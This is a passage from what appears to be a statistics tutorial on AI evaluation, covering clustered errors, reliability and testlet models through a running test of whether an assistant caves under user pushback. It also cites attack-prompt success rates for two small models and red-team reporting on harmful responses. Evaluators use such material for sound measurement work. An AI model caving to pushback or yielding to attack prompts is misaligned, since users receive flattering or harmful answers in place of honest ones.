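Suppose the assistant's 28 holds are split across the clusters as 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1. The average cluster total is 3.5, so the sums are 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5. Their squares add up to 16, and the standard error is √16 / 40, or 0.100.

### Why eight clusters need a wider interval

The formula estimates the spread between scenarios from only eight totals. It measures that spread around the observed average instead of the true one, which makes the result slightly too small. The evaluator can correct this by averaging each cluster and dividing the standard deviation of the eight averages by √8, which gives 0.107.

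The estimated spread is also uncertain. A normal interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, doesn't account for this. A t interval replaces 1.96 with a multiplier that depends on the number of clusters. With eight clusters the multiplier is 2.36, and the assistant's interval runs from 45% to 95%. If cluster averages follow a normal distribution, Miller's formula with the 1.96 multiplier gives intervals that contain the true rate only about 89% of the time.

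Neither interval works for an assistant that holds on all 40 probes, because its standard error of zero implies that the true rate is certainly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply to Miller that evaluators with little data should use Bayesian intervals. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies normal intervals for large samples.) If every rate is equally plausible beforehand, 40 independent holds give a 95% interval that starts at 91%. If the five wordings always agree, there are only eight independent observations, and the interval starts at 66%.

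Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian model for clusters gives a result between these extremes. Each scenario has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the assistant's overall rate. A parameter d controls how much the scenarios' rates differ, and the within-cluster correlation is 1 / (1 + d). The method averages over plausible values of d, giving more weight to those that fit the assistant's answers better.

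In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals covered the true rate too rarely when data were scarce, with or without clustered standard errors. Only the Bayesian clustered interval had the right coverage at every sample size. The simulations favored it, because the data came from the distributions it assumes, which imply an average ρ of about 0.6. When they tried other distributions of the overall rate, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones. They did not test a t interval, which is probably adequate for rates in the middle of the range.

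The correction matters less as the number of clusters grows. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) has 22 clusters of tasks and reports its main result with and without a resampling method designed for small numbers of clusters. With the method, the p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018, which did not change the conclusion.

An evaluator can also use information about ρ from outside the test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tried this on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each school mathematics problem. Qiu repeatedly drew tests of 100 problems. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that ignored the templates contained the true score in 99% of the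 tests with 100 templates and 51% of the tests with ten.

Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to the clustered standard error, raised coverage from 51% to 85%. Widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect, with ρ estimated from other questions, raised it to 93%. In the pushback test, ρ could be estimated from other assistants' answers to the same probes. But ρ may differ between systems, and a borrowed value would make the interval too narrow for an assistant whose results vary unusually widely between scenarios.

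### How large the correlation is in practice

In Miller's results, clustered standard errors on three benchmarks were 1.10 to 3.05 times the ordinary ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which includes each mathematics question in ten languages. That ratio implies a ρ of about 0.28, close to the value in the running example.

Dependence affects other evaluations to widely varying degrees. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when models mention individuals by name, had four models answer each of 120 prompts five times, and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each of its rules, and a model's answers to questions from the same rule are nearly interchangeable. At an accuracy of 75%, accounting for this dependence widens the margin of error from 1.2 points to 7.5. Qiu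 also analysed SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems fix faults in software from 12 repositories.

| What a cluster shares | Answers per cluster | ρ | Design effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One maintenance rule | 45 | 0.90 | 40 |
| One mathematics template | 10 | 0.74 | 7.7 |
| One question in ten languages | 10 | 0.28 | 3.5 |
| One prompt, asked repeatedly | 20 | 0.26 | 5.9 |
| One software repository | 20 | 0.04 | 1.7 |

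The figure for mathematics templates is high partly because Qiu averaged 16 attempts at each problem, which reduces random noise. A pushback test with many runs per probe might reach similar values. At a ρ of 0.74, its 40 probes would give about as much information as ten independent ones.

Accounting for clustering does not always change the conclusion. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compares four models' research proposals in 1,200 pairs, six per research context. Resampling whole contexts widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, but the models ranked in the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

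### Comparing two assistants on the same probes

When two assistants answer the same probes, a scenario that is hard for both lowers both scores, so its effect largely cancels out of the difference. Miller therefore recommends subtracting one assistant's score from the other's on each probe and applying the clustered formula to the differences. If both have a standard error of 0.102 and their errors correlate at 0.5, the standard error of the difference is also 0.102. Treating the two scores as unrelated would give 0.145.

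Even the paired comparison is imprecise. The true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 29 percentage points, for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. Eight scenarios are enough to distinguish an assistant that holds 80% of the time from one that holds 50%, but not reliably from one that holds 65%.

*Who Gets Named* argues against applying an ordinary design effect when comparing models on the same prompts, because sharing prompts makes the comparison more precise. This is right for the part of the difficulty that all models share, but the difference between two models can also vary from cluster to cluster.

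Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of clustering on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. For each of the nine neighbouring pairs among the top ten models on a leaderboard, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect the observed gap with 80% probability. The benchmark was too small for four of the nine pairs if questions were treated as independent, and for six after a correction for clustering by subject. For most pairs the correction was small. For one pair, the differences between the two models' scores had a within-subject correlation of only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject this gave a design effect of 31.5, which raised the number of questions needed to detect a 6.6-point gap from 432 to 13,621.

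The result depends on what counts as a cluster. When Kotawala grouped the questions by difficulty, the benchmark was too small for all nine pairs. That is probably too pessimistic, because a grouping adds to the error only if another version of the test would contain a different mix of groups, and a new MMLU-Pro would presumably have a similar share of hard questions. Qiu demonstrates this effect with MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. When Qiu built tests from 12 of its 35 combinations of subject and level, ordinary intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time, compared with 99% when the mix of subjects and levels stayed constant.

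In the pushback test, scenarios count as clusters because a new version of the test would use new scenarios. If the evaluator has fixed the mix at four clear questions and four borderline ones, the average difference between the two kinds should not count towards the error.

### Reliability and Cronbach's alpha

With many assistants, the evaluator also wants to know how well the test separates them. Reliability is the share of the variation in their scores that comes from the trait. To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each answer as a number on a continuous scale and suppose that assistants differ in three ways:

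- Their general steadiness has a variance of 1.
- Their particular reaction to each scenario has a variance of 1.
- What remains on each probe has a variance of 3.

The last two give the same ρ as before, since 1 / (1 + 3) is 0.25. Averaging over eight scenarios divides the scenario variance by 8, and averaging over 40 probes divides the remainder by 40:

variance of scores = 1 + 1/8 + 3/40 = 1.2

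reliability = 1 / 1.2 = 0.83

The usual estimate of reliability is Cronbach's alpha, which the evaluator can calculate without knowing any of these variances. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the formula for a test of n probes:

α = n / (n − 1) × (1 − sum of the probe variances / variance of the total score)

Each probe here has a variance of 5, so the 40 variances sum to 200. The total score has a variance of 40² × 1.2, or 1,920. Alpha is therefore 40/39 × (1 − 200/1,920), or 0.92.

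Alpha is too high because it takes all covariance between probes as evidence of the trait. Two probes from different scenarios have a covariance of 1, all of it from general steadiness. Two wordings of one scenario have a covariance of 2, and half of that comes from the assistants' reactions to that scenario. (A response bias can inflate alpha in the same way.)

An evaluator who trusted the 0.92 would put the standard error of each score at 0.31 standard deviations of the trait, when it is actually 0.45. The evaluator would then treat a difference of 0.87 between two assistants' scores as significant, but the difference must be at least 1.24.

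Alpha is even less useful for deciding how to lengthen the test:

| Design | Probes | True reliability | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 scenarios, 5 wordings | 40 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 8 scenarios, 20 wordings | 160 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| 32 scenarios, 5 wordings | 160 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Going from 40 probes to 160 raises true reliability far more if the evaluator writes new scenarios than if they reword existing ones, but alpha is the same for both 160-probe tests. With only eight scenarios, adding more wordings would never raise true reliability above 0.89.

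Computing alpha from the eight cluster totals instead of the 40 answers corrects this. In this example it gives exactly 0.83. In *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests*, Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991) warned that ignoring testlets can seriously bias reliability estimates, and used two reading tests to show how to calculate reliability correctly.

Reliability depends on what would change if the evaluator ran the test again, which is why alpha can overstate it here even though statisticians often describe alpha as a lower bound. If only the wordings changed and the eight scenarios stayed the same, the assistants' reactions to those scenarios would recur and count as part of what the test measures. The reliability would then be 1.125 / 1.2, or 0.94, and alpha is below that. *A Test Can Have Multiple Reliabilities* cites a proof by Roderick McDonald that the bound holds if a finite number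 of common factors underlies all the questions the test could have asked. Eight fixed scenarios meet that condition, but an unlimited supply of new scenarios, each with its own factor, does not.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to handle many such sources of variation at once. They called each source, such as the scenario, template or judge, a facet. The evaluator first estimates how much variation each facet contributes (a G-study) and then uses the estimates to predict the reliability of other designs (a D-study). The design table above is a small D-study with known variances, which in practice the evaluator has to estimate from data.

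In the pushback test, all scenarios use the same templates. The generalizability coefficient, which plays the role of reliability, is then

G = V_trait / (V_trait + V_scenario / n_s + V_template / n_t + V_rest / (n_s × n_t))

where n_s and n_t are the numbers of scenarios and templates. V_scenario and V_template measure how much assistants differ in their reactions to particular scenarios and templates. A template that makes every assistant waver equally does not affect their ranking, so it does not enter the formula.

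The advice to add scenarios can be wrong once the template term is included. Suppose 1 of the 3 units of remaining variance actually comes from assistants' reactions to templates.

| Scenarios × templates | G without template reactions | G with template reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| 8 × 20 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 16 × 10 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 32 × 5 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

With template reactions, 32 scenarios do worse than eight scenarios with more templates, because the same five templates appear in every scenario, so their effects never average out. Writing unrelated wordings for all 32 scenarios would restore the 0.95, but the evaluator could no longer tell which kinds of wording cause trouble.

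The evidence on the size of such effects is mixed. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, asked models knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark with four versions of the instructions. All instruction effects together contributed 2.7% of the variance of the average score, against about 80% for the choice of questions. Messing excluded a fifth version that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, which led many replies to run on and be cut off. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the instructions' share to 70%. Wording therefore mattered little in this test as long as every version asked for the same kind of answer. Answers under pushback may be more sensitive, since Gupta and colleagues found that moving a formatting instruction changed caving by as much as 19 points.

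The choice of judge can matter much more. On a safety benchmark, Messing found that differences between three AI judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%, and the wording of their instructions for less than 0.5% on its own. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions, instead of one of each, cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A full design, at 120 times the original cost, would have cut it by only another 5%.

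Repeated runs are also a facet, usually one that is easy to add but yields little new information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that ten ratings of the same answer by an AI judge gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Some leaderboards nevertheless base their intervals only on reruns of the same tasks. On one, Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals did not overlap for four of 16 neighbouring pairs of models. When Messing accounted for the choice of tasks and the software that runs each model, the intervals overlapped for all 16.

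Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, the probability of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so averaging many runs brings the variance of the question scores close to 1/12. At temperature zero, every probability above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. This turns the noise into differences between questions, which raises the variance between them to 1/4, and rerunning cannot reduce it.

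A low G may also mean that the parts of a test measure different things. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the theory to five models on four safety benchmarks, including one on sycophancy, with each model running inside four different software set-ups. G was 0.25, though with so few models the interval ran from 0 to 0.88. About 59% of the variance came from models doing relatively well on some benchmarks and badly on others. The projected G for 12 benchmarks and eight set-ups was only 0.51. Adding benchmarks raises G, but if they measure different dispositions, separate scores would be more informative than a dependable average.

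Sometimes the goal is to measure a profile. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) measures a model's pattern of preferences across outcomes, then calculates what share of that pattern is specific to one instrument, or way of asking. If that share is close to one, the result describes the combination of model and instrument rather than the model itself.

### Five simple scoring rules

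The evaluator still has to turn each cluster of five answers into a score. The table applies five rules to the assistant with cluster totals of 5, 5, 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1.

| Rule | Result | Assumes | Loses | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every probe, with clustered errors | 28 of 40 | Scenarios are independent | Differences in difficulty | Reporting a rate, with many scenarios |
| Keep one wording per scenario | 3 to 8 of 8, depending on the wordings | The kept wordings are typical | Four-fifths of the answers | Ordinary IRT, with many scenarios |
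| Average each cluster | 70% | Scenarios deserve equal weight | Which wordings failed | Reporting a rate, with few scenarios |
| Require all five holds | 3 of 8 | One failure is as bad as five | The difference between 0 and 4 holds | Requirements that allow no failures |
| Treat the total as one graded item | θ, from eight totals | Totals are independent given θ | Which wordings failed | Placing many assistants on a trait scale |

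Counting and averaging give the same score when all clusters are the same size. But if one scenario has 25 wordings and the other seven have five each, counting gives the largest scenario 42% of the weight, while averaging gives it 12.5%.

Keeping only one wording of each scenario lowers the reliability in the worked example from 0.83 to 0.67. But an evaluator who can run 40 probes and has enough scenarios would do better with 40 scenarios in one wording each, which gives a reliability of 0.91. The templates should then rotate across scenarios so that the score doesn't depend on a single template. With this design, the evaluator can no longer check whether an assistant answers different wordings of a question in the same way.

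If an assistant passes a cluster only by holding on all five wordings, its score depends on how its failures are spread across clusters as well as how often it fails. An assistant that holds on each wording with probability 0.95, independently, passes a cluster with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77. Another assistant might hold on every wording of 80% of scenarios and on none of the others. It passes 80% of clusters, so it ranks higher despite giving way four times as often. The first assistant's score also falls as the evaluator adds wordings. With 20 per scenario, it would pass only 36% of clusters, while the second would still pass 80%.

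An evaluator may want this rule when one failure could do serious harm, but it hides how often failures happen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* describes a similar problem in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The card reports a response more harmful than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so if one such response was enough to flag a prompt, there could have been anywhere from 4 to 20 such responses out of 1,640. The card does not give the rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

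All-or-nothing scores are also harder to put error bars on. Qiu's study includes a score with the opposite rule, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. Estimates of ρ for this score ranged from 0.00 to 0.61, depending on which questions Qiu used. Intervals widened by the design effect contained the true score only 85% of the time on the test with 20 templates and 76% on the test with ten. An evaluator who uses an all-or-nothing rule should therefore report the ordinary rate beside it. A judge's errors also distort all-or-nothing scores more. If the judge independently misreads one hold in 20 as giving way, an assistant that always holds will pass only 77% of clusters.

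The graded item is the only one of the five rules that accounts for both dependence and differences in difficulty between scenarios. David Thissen, Lynne Steinberg and Jo Ann Mooney proposed this approach in 1989, treating all the questions on a passage as one item with several possible scores. The evaluator can use the graded response model, which Choi and colleagues applied to judges' ratings, and replace the rating with the number of holds in a cluster. Each cluster has one discrimination a and five thresholds b₁ to b₅, which the evaluator estimates from the answers. If the wordings of a scenario usually succeed or fail together, totals of 0 and 5 will be common, and the thresholds will lie close together.

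Under local independence, the steady assistant (θ = 1) had only a one in 700 chance of its five failures in one cluster. Scoring the cluster as a single graded item solves this problem. Suppose we estimate the item's first threshold at −1, with a = 1. The probability of no holds is then 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or 0.12. The five failures are now only mildly surprising, so they lower the estimate of θ much less than they would under local independence.

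The eight graded items need 48 parameters, compared with 80 for a two-parameter model of the 40 probes. But with 50 assistants and six possible totals per cluster, some totals will rarely occur. The evaluator can merge neighbouring totals, such as 0 with 1 and 2 with 3.

Grouping by scenario does not remove dependence between scenarios. An assistant that gives way only on the third template scores 4 in every cluster. An assistant that gives way on one template per cluster, but not always the same one, gets the same totals, so the graded model cannot distinguish the two. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to model all 40 answers individually.

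## Fitting testlet and bifactor models

A graded item replaces the five answers in a cluster with their total. A testlet model keeps all 40 answers. To account for the overlap among answers in the same cluster, it estimates how much more or less consistent each assistant is in each scenario than its overall consistency predicts.

### The testlet model

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1999), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, added this term to a standard IRT model and tried it on data from the SAT, the US college admissions test. In the pushback test, the probability that assistant i holds on probe j, which belongs to scenario s, is

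P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j(θ_i − b_j + γ_is)))

As before, θ is the assistant's general steadiness, b is the difficulty of the probe and a is its discrimination. The new term γ is the cluster effect, which has one value for each assistant on each scenario and applies to all five wordings. An assistant that has only partly learned the fact behind a scenario has a negative γ there, which makes it less likely to hold under each of the five wordings.

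The model assumes that the cluster effects γ for scenario s are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ_s², and that they are independent of θ and of the effects for other scenarios. Given θ and γ, the answers are independent. If σ_s² is zero for every scenario, the model reduces to the ordinary two-parameter model.

Luo (2018), in *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, writes the equation with a minus sign before γ. The sign doesn't affect the fit, because the normal distribution is symmetric, but interpreting individual cluster effects requires knowing which sign the software uses.

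In 2005 Wen-Chung Wang and Mark Wilson published a Rasch version, in which every discrimination is 1:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − b_j + γ_is)))

This version estimates the variance of θ from the answers instead of fixing it at 1. *Asymptotically Correct Person Fit z-Statistics For the Rasch Testlet Model* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as widely used.

To see what the cluster effect does, suppose an assistant has θ = 0.5 and answers five wordings, each with b = 0 and a = 1. To keep the arithmetic short, let its cluster effect be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability.

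| Cluster effect | Holds on a given wording | Holds on all five | Holds on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.378 | 0.008 | 0.093 |
| 0 | 0.622 | 0.093 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.365 | 0.0002 |
| Average of the three | 0.606 | 0.155 | 0.034 |
| Independent answers at the same rate | 0.606 | 0.082 | 0.010 |

The assistant has a 0.155 probability of holding on all five wordings, nearly twice the 0.082 expected if responses were independent with the same average rate. It is also more than three times as likely to fail on all five as it would be under independence.

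The cluster effect also changes how the model scores an assistant. The table gives the best-fitting θ and its standard error for two assistants that both score 30 out of 40, with all difficulties at 0 and a cluster variance of 1.

| Holds per scenario | Ordinary Rasch model | Rasch testlet model |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 1.10 (0.37) | 1.47 (0.57) |
| 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | 1.10 (0.37) | 1.24 (0.53) |

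Six perfect clusters suggest a high θ, and the testlet model can attribute the two complete failures partly to those scenarios. Its estimate of θ differs from the ordinary model's by little compared with the standard errors, but its standard error is about one and a half times as large. This extra uncertainty matters more in practice than the difference between the estimates. Bradlow and colleagues warn that an adaptive test that ignores it may stop too early.

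### The bifactor model

The testlet model has one number, σ_s², for how strongly a scenario's wordings depend on each other. A bifactor model lets every wording have its own:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(g_j θ_i + h_j z_is − d_j)))

Here z_is is assistant i's trait for scenario s, with a variance of 1. The general loading g_j and the cluster loading h_j measure how strongly each trait influences the probe, and d_j sets the difficulty.

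The testlet model is a special case. If we write the cluster effect as γ = σz, the expression inside its exponential becomes

a(θ − b + σz) = aθ + aσz − ab

so g = a, h = σa and d = ab. The ratio h / g is therefore σ for every wording of the scenario. If σ is 0.5, a wording with a general loading of 2 must have a cluster loading of 1, and a wording with a general loading of 1 must have a cluster loading of 0.5.

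This restriction can be wrong. Suppose one template is confusing, so that it measures steadiness poorly, but answers to it still depend as much as the others on knowing the fact. The testlet model has to lower both loadings together, while the bifactor model can lower only the general one. The price is more parameters. These are the numbers for 40 probes in eight clusters:

| Model | Parameters |
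|---|---|
| Rasch | 41 |
| Rasch testlet, one variance for all clusters | 42 |
| Rasch testlet, one variance per cluster | 49 |
| Two-parameter | 80 |
| Two-parameter testlet | 88 |
| Bifactor | 120 |

Both kinds of model explain dependence by a quantity that the evaluator can't observe. *Item Response Theory* (2021), a review of the field, describes an alternative called a Markov random field, which links the answers directly. If the system holds on one wording, its log-odds of holding on another rise by δ. A δ of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) says testlet and bifactor models are designed for dependence that comes from an unmodelled trait. Chen and Thissen distinguished this from dependence between items that are very similar in content or placed close together.

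An evaluator can search for the direct links without knowing the clusters in advance. But 40 probes have 780 possible links, far too many to estimate from a few dozen assistants unless nearly all are zero. In the pushback test the evaluator already knows the clusters, so the better choice is a testlet model, which has fewer parameters to estimate.

### How the fitting works

Marginal likelihood estimation averages over the unknown θ and γ. For one assistant and a trial value of θ, the program multiplies the probabilities of a scenario's five answers at each possible γ, then averages the products. The 0.155 in the first table was calculated this way. The program then multiplies the averages for the eight scenarios and averages the result over θ. It chooses the parameters that make all the assistants' answers most probable.

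Each assistant has nine unknowns, one θ and eight cluster effects (γ). Trying 15 values of each in every combination would take 15⁹ calculations, or about 38 billion. But each γ affects only one cluster, so the program can handle the clusters one at a time, which takes 8 × 15 × 15, or 1,800 calculations. The same shortcut works for bifactor models.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) starts from a guess and repeatedly draws a new random value for each unknown, given the data and the current values of the others. After many rounds, the draws show which values are plausible. Bradlow and colleagues used a version called a Gibbs sampler.

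Luo compared these two methods with a faster pairwise method, which uses only the relations between pairs of answers. The simulated tests had 30 questions in six clusters of five, with 100 data sets for each combination of sample size and cluster variance. With 500 respondents and a variance of 0.25, marginal likelihood failed to converge on 10 of the 100 data sets, and the pairwise method produced impossible negative variances on 26. MCMC never failed. With 2,000 respondents, all three methods worked on every data set. When the methods converged, they were about equally accurate. On real answers from 2,000 students, the pairwise method took one second, and the others took more than five minutes each.

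The equation alone doesn't determine the estimates. Adding 1 to every assistant's γ on a scenario and 1 to the difficulties of the scenario's five wordings leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the model fixes the average cluster effect at zero. Adding 0.3 to an assistant's θ and subtracting 0.3 from all eight of its cluster effects also leaves them unchanged, so the model assumes that the effects are independent, which makes eight effects in the same direction less plausible than a different θ.

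As a result, θ represents whatever the eight scenarios have in common. If all eight were medical questions, θ would include steadiness specific to medical questions, and you could not detect this from the cluster effects.

### Small clusters and few assistants

The bifactor model can't estimate both cluster loadings freely when a cluster has only two wordings. Two wordings have only one association beyond the general trait, and it depends on the product of their cluster loadings. Loadings of 0.9 and 0.4 give the same product as 0.6 and 0.6, so both pairs fit the data equally well. The evaluator has to set the two loadings equal or fix their ratio, as the testlet model does. A cluster of three wordings has three associations, just enough to estimate its three loadings.

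Even a single cluster variance is hard to estimate from few assistants. Suppose the assistants hold on about 72% of probes, so that P(1 − P) is about 0.2. Five answers then locate one assistant's cluster effect with an error variance of about 1 / (5 × 0.2), or 1, even if θ is known. With N assistants, the standard error of the estimated cluster variance is roughly

(σ² + 1) × √(2 / N)

With two wordings, the error variance is 2.5 instead of 1. For a true cluster variance of 0.25, this gives:

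| Assistants | Standard error, five wordings | Standard error, two wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

With 50 assistants, the evaluator can't tell a variance of 0.25 from zero in any one scenario. Estimating a single variance for all eight scenarios reduces the standard error to about 0.09. The Rasch testlet model with a shared variance is therefore a sensible starting point for a few dozen assistants. It would miss a scenario with an unusually large variance, but the evaluator can check the Q3 values for one.

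Published simulations offer little guidance for tests this small. According to Luo's review, Wang and Wilson recovered their model's parameters accurately with 200 respondents, the smallest sample they tried. *A Model Evaluation When Associations Exists Across Testlets* points out that earlier studies usually used at least five items per testlet and rarely two to four.

In *The Bayesian Covariance Structure Model for Testlets*, Fox, Wenzel and Klotzke (2021) model the covariance between answers directly instead of using cluster effects. In their simulations, this approach was more accurate than the usual testlet model when clusters were small, respondents were few or associations were weak.

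Their model also allows negative associations within a cluster, which the usual testlet model can't represent because a variance is never below zero. This matters when a cluster contains reversed questions, because a bias towards "yes" favours holding on some probes and giving way on others. In a cluster with two probes of each kind, the bias makes the scored answers more alike in two of the six pairs and less alike in the other four. On balance, this cancels some of the association from the shared question, so the estimated cluster variance is too low. The evaluator can correct for this by adding a bias term for each assistant that raises the log-odds of "yes" on every probe.

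### Reading the cluster variance

A cluster variance is easiest to interpret next to the variance of θ. If both are 1, assistants differ as much in their particular reactions to the scenario as in their general steadiness. The next table shows what different cluster variances mean for an assistant with θ = 1 on a probe with b = 0 and a = 1. The last column uses the same approximation as above, with the same variance for all eight scenarios.

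| Cluster variance | Chance of holding if γ is one standard deviation below average | Standard error of θ from 40 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Luo's real data came from reading questions in a Saudi university admissions test. Depending on the estimation method, the variance was 0.03 to 0.18 for three of the four passages and 0.52 to 0.64 for the fourth. Paraphrases of a single question have more in common than different questions about a passage, so their variance will probably be larger.

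### Choosing between models

An evaluator can compare models by hiding some answers, fitting each model to the rest, and seeing which predicts the hidden answers better. The evaluator has to decide which answers to hide. In the first worked case, the testlet model gives the assistant a 0.76 chance of holding on the fifth wording after four holds, and a 0.41 chance after four failures. A model that assumes independence gives 0.61 in both cases if θ is known. Hiding single answers will therefore favour the testlet model if cluster effects are real.

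That comparison doesn't show how well a model predicts behaviour in new scenarios, where γ is unknown. To test this, the evaluator should hide whole scenarios for some assistants and compare the probabilities the models give to the full pattern of five answers. In the worked case, five holds have probability 0.155 under one model and 0.082 under the other.

Information criteria score a model fitted to all the answers by subtracting a penalty for each parameter from its log-likelihood. The penalty per parameter is 1 under the Akaike criterion and half the logarithm of the number of respondents under the Bayesian criterion, or 1.96 with 50 assistants. The bifactor model has 32 more parameters than the two-parameter testlet model, so to be preferred it would have to raise the log-likelihood by more than 32 under the Akaike criterion and more than about 63 under the Bayesian criterion.

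A third check is to shuffle the cluster labels. The evaluator randomly assigns the 40 probes to eight false clusters of five and refits the model. If the model fits almost as well as it did with the real labels, its improvement over a simpler model came mostly from its added flexibility. In the pushback test, each false cluster should contain one probe from each template, as the real clusters do. Otherwise, a false cluster with three probes from the same template could pick up an effect of phrasing.

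Hardy and colleagues used all three methods on their leaderboard data, with six benchmarks as the clusters. They compared six structures, fitting each to many small random samples of questions. The comparative fit index in the table measures how well a structure reproduces the associations between questions. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.95 is a common standard for good fit. Held-out accuracy is the probability that the fitted model ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random ranking would score 0.5.

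| Structure | Fit, real labels | Fit, shuffled labels | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated trait for each benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general trait | 0.76 | no labels to shuffle | 0.90 |
| Benchmark traits that all depend on a general trait | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Benchmark traits that may correlate freely | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
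| Bifactor with correlated benchmark traits | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The most flexible structure, the correlated bifactor, fits better with random labels (0.87) than the ordinary bifactor does with the real ones (0.84). It also had the best information criteria values in every sample, but its held-out accuracy was only 0.77. An evaluator who looked only at fit would have chosen a structure that predicts poorly and hardly depends on which benchmark a question comes from.

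Held-out accuracy alone is also not enough to choose a model. A model with separate, unrelated traits predicts held-out answers as well as the bifactor model does, but it reproduces the associations between benchmarks very poorly. It probably predicts well because an AI system's other answers on the same benchmark are enough to predict a held-out one, whether or not any general trait exists. Hardy and colleagues chose the ordinary bifactor model, which did well on both measures.

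Questions in a benchmark are much less alike than paraphrases of one question, so shuffling should reduce the fit more in the pushback test than it does for benchmarks. If it doesn't, the evaluator should suspect that something other than the scenarios, such as the templates or model family, is causing most of the dependence.

### Testlet and cluster models of AI systems

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch testlet model to 17 open LLMs that graded students' short answers to science questions. Each student answer was a probe, and an LLM scored 1 if it gave the answer the same label as the experts did, out of five possible labels. The answers to one question formed a cluster, so γ represents how much better or worse an LLM grades answers to that question than its overall ability predicts.

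With so few graders, Cong and colleagues added penalties that pull the estimates towards zero. The penalties are equivalent to normal priors with a variance of 1 for ability and 0.2 for the cluster effects. Because they chose the cluster variance in advance, their results do not measure how much graders' performance varies from question to question. The heavier penalty on cluster effects also keeps them separate from ability. Without the penalties, a grader's estimated ability could rise while all of its cluster effects fell by the same amount.

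Estimates of grader ability from two random halves of the student answers correlated at 0.99 or above. The correlation may be this high partly because each question's answers were split between the halves, so a grader who was especially good at some questions would do well on them in both. Splitting by question would have tested whether ability carries over to new questions. The difficulty estimates, which depend on comparing graders, were less stable, correlating at about 0.79 between random halves of the graders.

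An evaluator may not know which prompts in a benchmark belong together. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) infer the clusters from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They group prompts with similar embeddings and assume that every prompt in a group has the same probability of success. They try many numbers of groups and give more weight to those that fit the answers better. The final score averages the groups equally, so ten near-copies of a prompt together count no more than one distinctive prompt.

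The method was tested on two small models, Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, using four sets of attack prompts with 25 responses to each prompt. It reduced the error in predicting held-out results by 4% to 73%. Counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The choice of clusters can change which model looks safer. These are the estimated success rates for one set of attacks, with 95% intervals:

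| How the prompts count | Mamba-2.8B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt separately | 31% (22–40%) | 21% (13–28%) |
| Clusters from embeddings | 26% (24–28%) | 24% (24–24%) |
| Clusters labelled by people | 20% (20–20%) | 23% (23–24%) |

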